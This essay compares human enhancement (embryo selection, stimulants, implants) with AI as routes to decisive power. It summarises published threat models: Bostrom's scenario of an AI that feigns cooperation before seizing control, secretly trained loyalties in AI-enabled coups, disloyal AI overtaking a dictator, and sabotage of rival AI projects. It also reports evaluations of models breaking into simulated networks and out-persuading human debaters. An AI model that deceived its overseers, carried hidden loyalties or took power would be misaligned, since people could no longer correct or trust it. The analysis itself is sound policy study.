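Many embryos never become babies. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting the effect of selection on disease, was the first model of its kind to allow for this, and it showed that earlier models had overestimated the benefits. The same is true for intelligence. If only five of a couple's ten embryos could lead to a birth, the parents are in effect choosing among five, and Nucleus's expected gain drops from 7.2 points to 5.4.

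The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying data come from Europeans. In the 2026 sibling paper, the score kept about 66 per cent of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 people.

In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict IQ, height and several other traits. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The watchdog objected in particular that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. This objection is fair even if the average gain is real, because with a score that explains 19 per cent of the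 variation, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Medical societies also oppose polygenic screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that it is not ready for clinical practice and should be used only in supervised research (ASRM, 2025). The society's full report, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), rules out any use of the test for non-medical traits. Three other genetics and fertility societies have advised against clinical use, according to the Progress Educational Trust. These statements mostly concern disease, where a doctor has to show that a test benefits the patient. A couple who would otherwise pick an embryo at random may reasonably accept weaker evidence.

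Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided. The sibling data make a gain of zero unlikely, but a couple with five usable embryos should probably expect at most about 5 points. CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions in December 2026.

### Drugs, exoskeletons and implants

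Embryo selection can't enhance people who are already adults, but they can take stimulants. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions, without telling them which was which. The volunteers had to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On the drugs they worked longer and tried more combinations, but their final knapsacks were worth less. They found the best answer about half of the time with or without a drug. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly for attention and sleep disorders, and no regulator has approved one to make healthy people cleverer.

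Powered exoskeletons help a little more. Patrick Slade and colleagues at Stanford built a motorised boot that adjusts its push to the wearer's stride. When they tested it outdoors in 2022, healthy volunteers walked 9 per cent faster than in ordinary shoes and used 17 per cent less energy over the same distance. Shops now sell powered hip braces to hikers, and factories buy suits that support workers' backs. These products are useful, but none would let anyone do the invulnerable man's job at the power station.

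Brain implants have the most impressive results, and they restore lost abilities. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turned the signals into words. Over about eight months it got 97.5 per cent of the words right. He communicated at around 32 words a minute, while most people talk at about 160. Neuralink, the best-known implant company, said in January 2026 that it had 21 people in its trials. Trials of implants like these are for people with paralysis or other serious disabilities.

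### How far this is from leaving the human range

A gain of 7 points is about half a standard deviation, or one step on the Swedish army's nine-point scale. Swedish men one step above average were more likely than average men to run a large company, but hardly any of them did.

Comparing siblings gives a better estimate of the genes' own effect. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* also compared siblings' careers. Its results imply that the best of ten embryos would end up about 0.17 standard deviations higher in occupational status and 0.11 higher in family income than an average embryo from the same parents, differences that few people would notice.

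Starting with clever parents doesn't change this conclusion much. Suppose both have an IQ of 145 and pass on 60 per cent of their advantage, so their embryos average 127. The best of ten would have an expected IQ of about 134. Roughly one person in 85 scores that high, including more than 100,000 in Sweden alone.

People with very high genetic scores for cognitive ability are less exceptional in ability itself. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that people three standard deviations above average on such a score were only one to two standard deviations above average in cognitive and educational outcomes.

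Iterated embryo selection might go much further. Scientists would choose the best embryo, turn its stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these with cells from other selected embryos, and repeat. Several generations of breeding would then take much less time than one child takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add as much as 130 IQ points, well past the human range. The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Biologists have bred mice this way, but nobody has reported a human birth.

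Animal breeding gives the idea some support. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 commercial line on the same feed. At eight weeks the older type weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer type 4.2. But modern meat chickens have leg and heart problems, and breeders could discard birds that turned out badly. A child 130 points above average would have a genetic score about 12 standard deviations above the mean, and nobody knows whether the variants' effects would still add up that far out.

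Editing many genes at once would avoid repeated rounds, but SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes it as "quite a few years away".

Enhancement is also slow. Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with polygenic scores in 2021, who will reach adulthood in the late 2030s. A child selected with Nucleus's September 2026 model would turn 18 in 2045 at the earliest and 50 in 2077, and most national leaders are over 50. The invulnerable man could surprise a government in an afternoon, but a government would have decades to tax, regulate, copy or ban an enhanced generation.

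### Whether an enhanced minority would dominate

*Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) argued that people should consider the moral questions now if enhancement could become feasible within their lifetimes. Philosophers had already begun to ask whether equal rights could survive large differences in ability.

Most countries let guardians make some decisions, such as those about money, for adults with serious intellectual disabilities, usually on the grounds that these adults would otherwise harm themselves by mistake. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Daniel Wikler asked why much cleverer people couldn't use the same argument to justify making decisions for everyone else.

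Wikler pointed out that society helps to set the threshold for competence. Someone who can understand a lease is fit to sign one, and being cleverer doesn't make anyone fitter, but society decides how complicated leases are. If most people became much more intelligent, they might redesign contracts, taxes and medical choices to suit themselves. People who had managed well before would then be unable to cope, and the case for giving them guardians would be as good as it is for some people today. Equal civil liberties may therefore depend on people being roughly equal in intelligence, much as Hobbes thought the need for law depended on their being roughly equal in physical strength.

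This argument works only if enhanced people are a majority, or a minority that already designs the institutions. It also assumes that people who can't cope would lose their rights instead of getting help. Millions of adults who find their tax returns too difficult already hire accountants, and they keep the right to own property. But competence tests can be abused, as when several southern American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended the tests in 1965.

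Allen Buchanan was more optimistic. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argued that enhancing one person needn't harm others. Literacy, vaccination and mobile phones benefit people more when others have them too, and a cleverer researcher may find a cure that everyone can use. Governments also want productive citizens, so they have reason to subsidise useful enhancements, as they do schools.

Buchanan's argument is convincing about wealth and knowledge, but less convincing about rank, because everybody can benefit from a cure while only a few people can sit in parliament. Access to enhancement is also unequal for now. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Those families can usually also give their children money and useful friends, which probably help more than 7 IQ points.

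In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) and a 2004 article, Francis Fukuyama argued that political equality rests on the belief that all human beings share an essence that matters more than differences in beauty, skin colour or intelligence. He feared that if some people changed that essence, they might claim greater rights and the rest might find it hard to refuse. However, people have long known that intelligence varies a great deal. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson himself owned several hundred slaves over his lifetime, which shows how easily people ignore a principle that conflicts with their interests.

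The size of the enhancement matters a lot in this dispute. If 1,000 of every 100,000 babies gained 7.2 IQ points, about 64 of them would have an IQ above 130, along with about 2,250 of the other 99,000. The enhanced would then make up less than 3 per cent of the very bright. If they gained 65 points instead, which is Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for five rounds of iterated selection, about 630 of them would have an IQ above 160, along with three of the other 99,000, so this small group would include nearly all the most brilliant people of its generation.

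The invulnerable man lacks people to carry out his orders, but thousands of clever people could staff the ministries themselves. They could join a government by passing its entrance exams, without having to seize it from outside. However, they would have different parents, countries and politics, and would compete with one another for the same jobs, so they would form a coalition only if something made them act together.

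The Indian Civil Service is a rough precedent. Around 1900, about a thousand officials, nearly all of them British and mostly chosen by a difficult examination, administered more than 200 million people. They saw themselves as a distinct group and were backed by an army, but they still depended on hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers.

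## The argument that AI could give its controller a decisive advantage

Children selected for intelligence would take decades to grow up, and as adults they would disagree about politics like everyone else. A company that has trained an AI model, by contrast, can start thousands of copies in an afternoon and give them all the same instructions. Several writers therefore think AI could give its *controller* (the person, company or state whose instructions it follows) the decisive strategic advantage needed for world domination.

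Other writers fear that AI systems would take power for themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the extinction doctrine, and calls the view that AI could give its controller a decisive advantage the dominance doctrine. Writers in both camps expect AI to become far more capable than people quite soon, but only those who hold the dominance doctrine expect its makers to keep control of it. Both camps reason in much the same way about how AI could overpower everyone else, so an argument for one doctrine often supports the other. A third view, the replacement doctrine, is that AI will do much of people's work without overturning the balance of power.

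### From a small lead to a decisive one

The dominance doctrine has three steps. First, AI systems learn to do AI research, so whoever has the best systems improves them fastest and widens its lead. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that nobody else has. Finally, it uses or threatens to use them to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes six abilities that would help an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists them as amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of the world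 combined. The AI needn't start with all six, because it can use one to gain others. A system that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills, for example, whereas the invulnerable man can't use his strength to become more persuasive.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself, and it comes to do more of this work than they do. It becomes superintelligent, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and then carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start so they can't resist. The AI in this scenario acts for itself, but a controller with an obedient AI could take a similar route.

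Whether one project gets that far ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom compared that time with the usual gap between competing projects. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite went up about four months after Sputnik. If the change took a few weeks, the leading project would probably finish before its nearest rival began, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and perhaps none would dominate.

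In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang imagine an AI that could do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A company six months ahead of its rival when this began would make five years' worth of progress before the rival reached the same point. The rival would then speed up too, but it would still be six months behind, and six months would now mean a much larger gap in ability.

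In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years once AI can replace human researchers. They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. The computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods have added roughly another threefold gain each year, and improvements made after training have added a further threefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

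The argument is weaker at its second step, from a lead in AI to a lead in military force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not gain control of the world. Several countries now have them, which makes a decisive advantage even harder to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that leaves rivals' nuclear forces intact from a "strategic monopoly", which removes those forces as a threat. AI might achieve a strategic monopoly by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or by designing an effective missile defence.

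Such a system would have to be almost perfect. If a rival launched 1,500 warheads and the defence stopped 99 per cent of them, 15 would get through. The leader would also have to trust a defence that nobody had tested in a real attack. A large lead in AI could therefore fall well short of a decisive advantage.

### Copies instead of genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an argument that does not depend on AI being a genius. He assumed that AI systems were only about as capable as people and asked how many of them there would be. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so anyone who has just trained one already has enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated that those computers could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

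Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or 317 million copies for a year. If training took only a thousandth as much computation, that computation could still run 317,000 copies for a year, more than half the number of people in the British civil service.

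Karnofsky worried that AI systems might act together against humanity, but someone who controlled that many systems could use them to govern. The invulnerable man could check on only 96 officials a day. Hendrycks and colleagues' 10,000 copies, working day and night at 100 times human speed, could do the equivalent of 144 million ten-minute checks a day, enough to go through the files of all 550,000 British civil servants about 260 times. No tyrant has ever been able to watch his officials so closely, though the copies would miss anything officials kept off their computers and couldn't hurry an interview.

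AI copies that all followed the same controller also wouldn't have to negotiate a coalition or worry about being thrown out of it later, as thousands of clever people would.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats Arendt's robot army as a serious possibility. Coups can fail when soldiers, officials and technicians refuse to take part. If AI could replace them, a handful of people might be able to seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

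Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law. A few people inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve them, then sell those models to the government and the army. Those models might also pass their loyalty on to later ones, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Finally, a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons.

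Machines would also change how a coup unfolds. Copies of one model would have much less reason than the officers Singh describes to wait and see what the others did. But if developers trained the model to refuse illegal orders and the training worked, all the copies might refuse at once, which could stop the coup without the free riding that keeps human officials from resisting. The training of military AI could therefore matter as much as the loyalty of the officer corps does now. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits to find secret loyalties in AI systems, and access to the most capable systems for several independent groups.

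In 2026 no army could fight without people. Drones do a growing share of the killing in modern wars, but soldiers still hold ground, guard prisoners and repair vehicles. A would-be dictator would also need legislators, generals and civil servants to approve the use of AI in the army and the ministries. Many people would therefore have to cooperate before AI made cooperators unnecessary, though most of them probably would not know they were helping with a coup. For example, a government that bought AI systems to save money could remove officials who might later have refused an unlawful order.

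### Why rivals might not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act against a leader before it is strong enough to rule alone, much as the weaker players do in the coalition model. A state close to a decisive advantage would frighten its rivals whether or not it could control the technology, so they would try to disable its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

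A rival could begin by spying on the project, then covertly sabotage it, for instance by having hackers or bribed employees tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Only one rival has to act, whereas officials resisting the invulnerable man might need thousands of colleagues to join them.

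This may be too optimistic about sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. The rival must also notice the project in time, and a training run that will give a decisive advantage may look much like one for an AI office assistant. Bombing would be more reliable, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so threats to bomb one might be as hard to believe as other kinds of nuclear blackmail.

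Sabotage also does less to protect people from their own government. A president who used AI to take over the courts and the army might seem no more dangerous to other states than before, so they would have little reason to risk a war over it.

### AI and the invulnerable man compared

| Property | The invulnerable man | An advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible, and he can be in only one place | As many copies as the available chips can run |
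| Speed | He thinks at human speed | Perhaps 100 times human speed when thinking, but experiments and factories still take time |
| Need for cooperators | He needs officials and soldiers if he wants to rule | Its controller needs engineers, chipmakers and power companies now, and perhaps very few people later |
| Physical weak points | None in his body, though his helpers can be hurt | Data centres, power supplies and chip factories |
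| Seizure or theft | Nobody can take his body from him | Thieves can copy the model, and a state can take over the company |
| How soon rivals match it | Never | Usually within months or a few years |
| Growth | None | Fast, and possibly faster as AI does more of the research |
| Obedience | His body does what he wants | Uncertain, especially for systems more capable than people |

The superpowered man can't do very much with his advantage, though it is permanent. An AI company's advantage could be far more useful, but the company could lose it in several ways.

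Theft is probably the easiest way for a rival to counter the company's advantage. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. A thief would still need many chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, but a rival state might already have them. The company could make theft harder by keeping the model in one heavily guarded building, but the model would then be easier to bomb than if copies were spread around the world.

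Rivals can also catch up. Amadori and colleagues quote an investor pitch in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. This hadn't happened by December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all still near the front, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. It could still happen if AI takes over most of the research, but the years when people did most of it offer little evidence that leads grow by themselves.

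The controller also depends on courts and governments in a way that the invulnerable man does not, because courts and police can take a company away from its owner. Owning a powerful model would therefore give its controller no personal safety until the model could protect that person from the state.

### Whether intelligence is what brings power

Bostrom begins his chapter on superpowers by claiming that humans dominate other animals because of a slightly larger set of mental abilities. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that much greater increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no such gain in power. Bostrom thought a supercomputer might be to us as a man is to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse.

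Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, develops this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from overseas. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge and organisation of a whole society, and a modern genius benefits from these about as much as Bob does. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which fits the weak link between ability and rank in the Swedish data.

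She also thinks people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build an atomic bomb, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, worked on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to invent better weapons by itself. What it could achieve would depend on what other people let it do, such as own property or hold a job, and on whether they acted on its advice.

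The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people today have far more of it than their prehistoric ancestors did, with much the same brains. They attribute the difference to technology, and see AI as one more technology that people can use. They doubt AI will do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They would therefore focus on limiting AI systems' power, for instance by restricting their permissions, rather than limiting their intelligence.

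*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) uses politicians to distinguish intelligence from power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Dwarkesh Patel writes, then Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

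These points are convincing about a single genius, and they count strongly against any story in which one clever machine talks or schemes its way to world power. They are much less of a problem for Karnofsky, because hundreds of thousands of copies are more like a society than like von Neumann. One of Patel's readers replied that thousands of near-identical copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else without any single AI having to outthink them. His example of Trevithick's Britain suggests that whoever owned such firms could become very powerful.

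Grace accepts that AI systems could probably take over the world if they were together as capable as a million human civilisations, but thinks they probably couldn't if they were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann. She also thinks AI may be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much mental work AI does, how much of that work serves a single controller, and how quickly the total grows.

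She says AI systems will probably not be paid, so the money they earn will go to their owners. This makes it harder for AI to gain power for itself, but it makes the owners richer. Narayanan and Kapoor's restrictions have a similar weakness, because a controller who wanted to dominate others would have no reason to restrict his own AI, so someone else would have to impose the limits.

Markets could impose some limits. In the reading group, one participant worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would first close its stock markets and make people sign for their shares in person. This seems right for such an obvious threat, since a trading program, like a billionaire, can own only what courts and exchanges recognize as its property.

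Grace also observes that arguments about superhuman AI seem to prove too much, since they apply to corporations. Corporations pursue their own goals and do things no individual could, yet they haven't taken over the world. She considers the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them. That reply becomes weaker as a company replaces its staff with AI.

In 2022 she also suggested that people using AI tools might do nearly as well as AI acting on its own, and gave the example of an artist with an image generator. That premise is much weaker now, because by late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone guiding each step. A person can still direct these agents, but doesn't do a comparable share of the work. This doesn't affect her point that societies bring power, but AI systems can now do more of what a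 society's members do.

### Pinker's Superman

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of superintelligence is confused. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he described intelligence as a collection of mechanisms suited to particular goals and environments (Aaronson 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). He therefore expected better and better gadgets but no all-powerful mind.

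Aaronson replied that he could describe a superintelligence without defining intelligence. His example was a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also similar simulations of von Neumann and other great minds, with thousands of copies of each, ordinary people would have little left to do but understand and carry out their ideas.

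Pinker answered that Einstein was not a genius outside his own field. Einstein's solution to the danger of nuclear war was a world government, and a faster Einstein would only have proposed it sooner. Pinker also said that science has to wait for experiments, so scientists who thought a thousand times faster would not make science advance a thousand times faster.

Experiments could greatly limit progress. If a research project is half thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only doubles its speed. If waiting takes up a tenth of the project, it goes almost ten times faster. Hendrycks and colleagues' tenfold acceleration is therefore plausible for work done almost entirely on computers, such as parts of AI research, but much less plausible for building and testing a missile defence.

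In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers because he thinks both ideas lump together many unrelated abilities. He says that although anyone can imagine a being who flies, has X-ray vision and can't be hurt, and would recognise him on sight, no amount of steroids would give a person those powers. Engineers built aeroplanes and X-ray machines separately, without using the idea of a "superpower".

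Aaronson agreed that being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible, but saw no physical reason why a much better mind than von Neumann's couldn't exist. The width of the birth canal and a limited supply of energy kept human brains small, and they did not evolve for advanced mathematics. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one machine should play music, send messages, keep a diary and do sums. The combination would have sounded as arbitrary as Superman's list of powers, but computers do all of these things. Aaronson added that we would already seem to have superpowers to people from a few centuries ago.

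Progress since then has mostly supported Aaronson's view. In 2022 Pinker said nobody used the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off what it could do. People now use its successors for all three. He also thought cars that drive better than people were years if not decades away, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Aaronson had said the rest of the decade would show whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, and AI systems have since proved important theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One general model can also do many jobs that Pinker thought would need separate gadgets.

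None of this shows that an AI could rule anyone. Even a person with Superman's powers would struggle to run a ministry, and Pinker is right that the word "superintelligence" makes it easy to assume abilities nobody has demonstrated, including the ability to govern.

### Games that no intelligence can win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that even if somebody built an AI a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do, it couldn't conquer the world alone. If it played chess with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, even a weak player like Hoel would beat it. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks a great human player with a 30-second head start would consistently win. As games become more complicated, resources and luck matter more and intelligence matters less.

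Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone AI has to defeat every nation on Earth. The AI starts with almost nothing, while humanity already occupies the whole map, and its opponents are too chaotic for it to predict. Hoel asks how an AI that can't even forecast next week's weather could conquer the world.

The examples have become less persuasive as AI has improved. A version of the chess program Leela trained for handicap games can start without its queen and still beat strong club players at fast chess. It would no doubt lose with only a king and pawns, so Hoel is right that some handicaps are too large, but skill can make up for more than most people would guess. AI models now also forecast the weather more accurately than traditional methods, often ten days or more ahead, though chaos still limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

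One of Hoel's readers pointed out that a plan can work whatever the weather. Another thought he was imagining the wrong sort of takeover. In this reader's view, people may hand over their decisions to AI because it decides well, until they are as helpless without it as they would be without electricity.

The main problem with applying Hoel's game to a controller is that a controller wouldn't start with nothing. A company or government that owns an advanced AI already has data centres, money, employees and customers. It could also win many small contests before anyone thought of it as a conqueror, much as Cortés gained allies before he attacked the capital. Hoel's argument is strong against a machine that escapes from a laboratory with no resources, but it has little bearing on a large state whose army already uses such a machine.

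### Whose power it would be

A controller can gain a decisive advantage only if the AI can defeat everyone else and still obeys the controller. These two requirements conflict to some extent. A system that could deceive foreign intelligence services could probably deceive its owner too, and in Bostrom's scenario the AI pretends to cooperate during one stage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people let AI improve itself at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control is the most likely result.

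Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat AI that pursues its own goals and people who misuse AI as separate routes to disaster. When people misuse AI, it may work exactly as they intend. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step along either route needs its own evidence, because evidence that a system is very capable doesn't show that safeguards will fail, and evidence that AI could cause great harm doesn't show that the harm would be permanent.

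Different safeguards also help in each case. Training an AI to obey its owner more reliably makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to an owner who wants to be a dictator. Training it to refuse unlawful orders would help against a dictator, but its makers would then have to make sure that it disobeys its owner only when it should.

The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for disloyal AI systems to take the country for themselves. The plotter would have to trust AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A dictator who had replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would have nobody left to switch it off if he discovered, like Superman in *Red Son*, that he had never controlled it.

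## What AI systems and their owners have gained so far

Bostrom's list of six abilities that would help an AI take over the world includes hacking, social manipulation and making money. Researchers have tested AI systems on all three, sometimes against very skilled people. The companies that own these systems have been selling them for several years, so we can also look at what the owners have gained.

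### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. One simulated attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. No model had done so before, but the network was small and weakly defended.

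AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. It hired a security company to help, asked the National Cyber Security Centre to review the design, and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat the network without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

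Zero Energy imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, its network managers and its researchers. The models began on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Their goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator, and AISI gave them no other guidance. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

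Several conditions made this easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Automated software protected the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
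- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the computers they should have had to break into first.

The router mistake and the lack of defenders are probably the most important of these. A good security team would have many chances to notice an intruder who experiments for 15 hours. But a human expert steering the model, or a bigger budget, might have improved the results.

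Tests on real products have had less dramatic results. The security company Irregular had models look for unknown flaws in software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39 per cent on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63 per cent on easy ones, up from 14 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

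Even so, this power can be used in many places at once, unlike the invulnerable man's. Anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of GPT-6.2 Astra, which could steal secrets or shut down systems all on the same day. A thousand median runs would cost about $168,000. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them.

The safeguards limit customers much more than they limit the owner. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests when testers try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. But the company can provide a version without the cyber safeguards, as it did for AISI, so the safeguards would not stop someone who controlled the model from using it for an attack.

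### Changing people's minds

AI systems are also fairly good at changing what people believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less, which suggests that the company with the biggest model won't necessarily have the most persuasive one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

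A second group of experiments compared AI with expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, a volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell volunteers which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours researching them, and the best could win £1,000.

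| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first column of figures compares each group with a non-political chat. The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

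The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded volunteers about as well as true ones, and the volunteers could hardly tell when their partner was getting things wrong.

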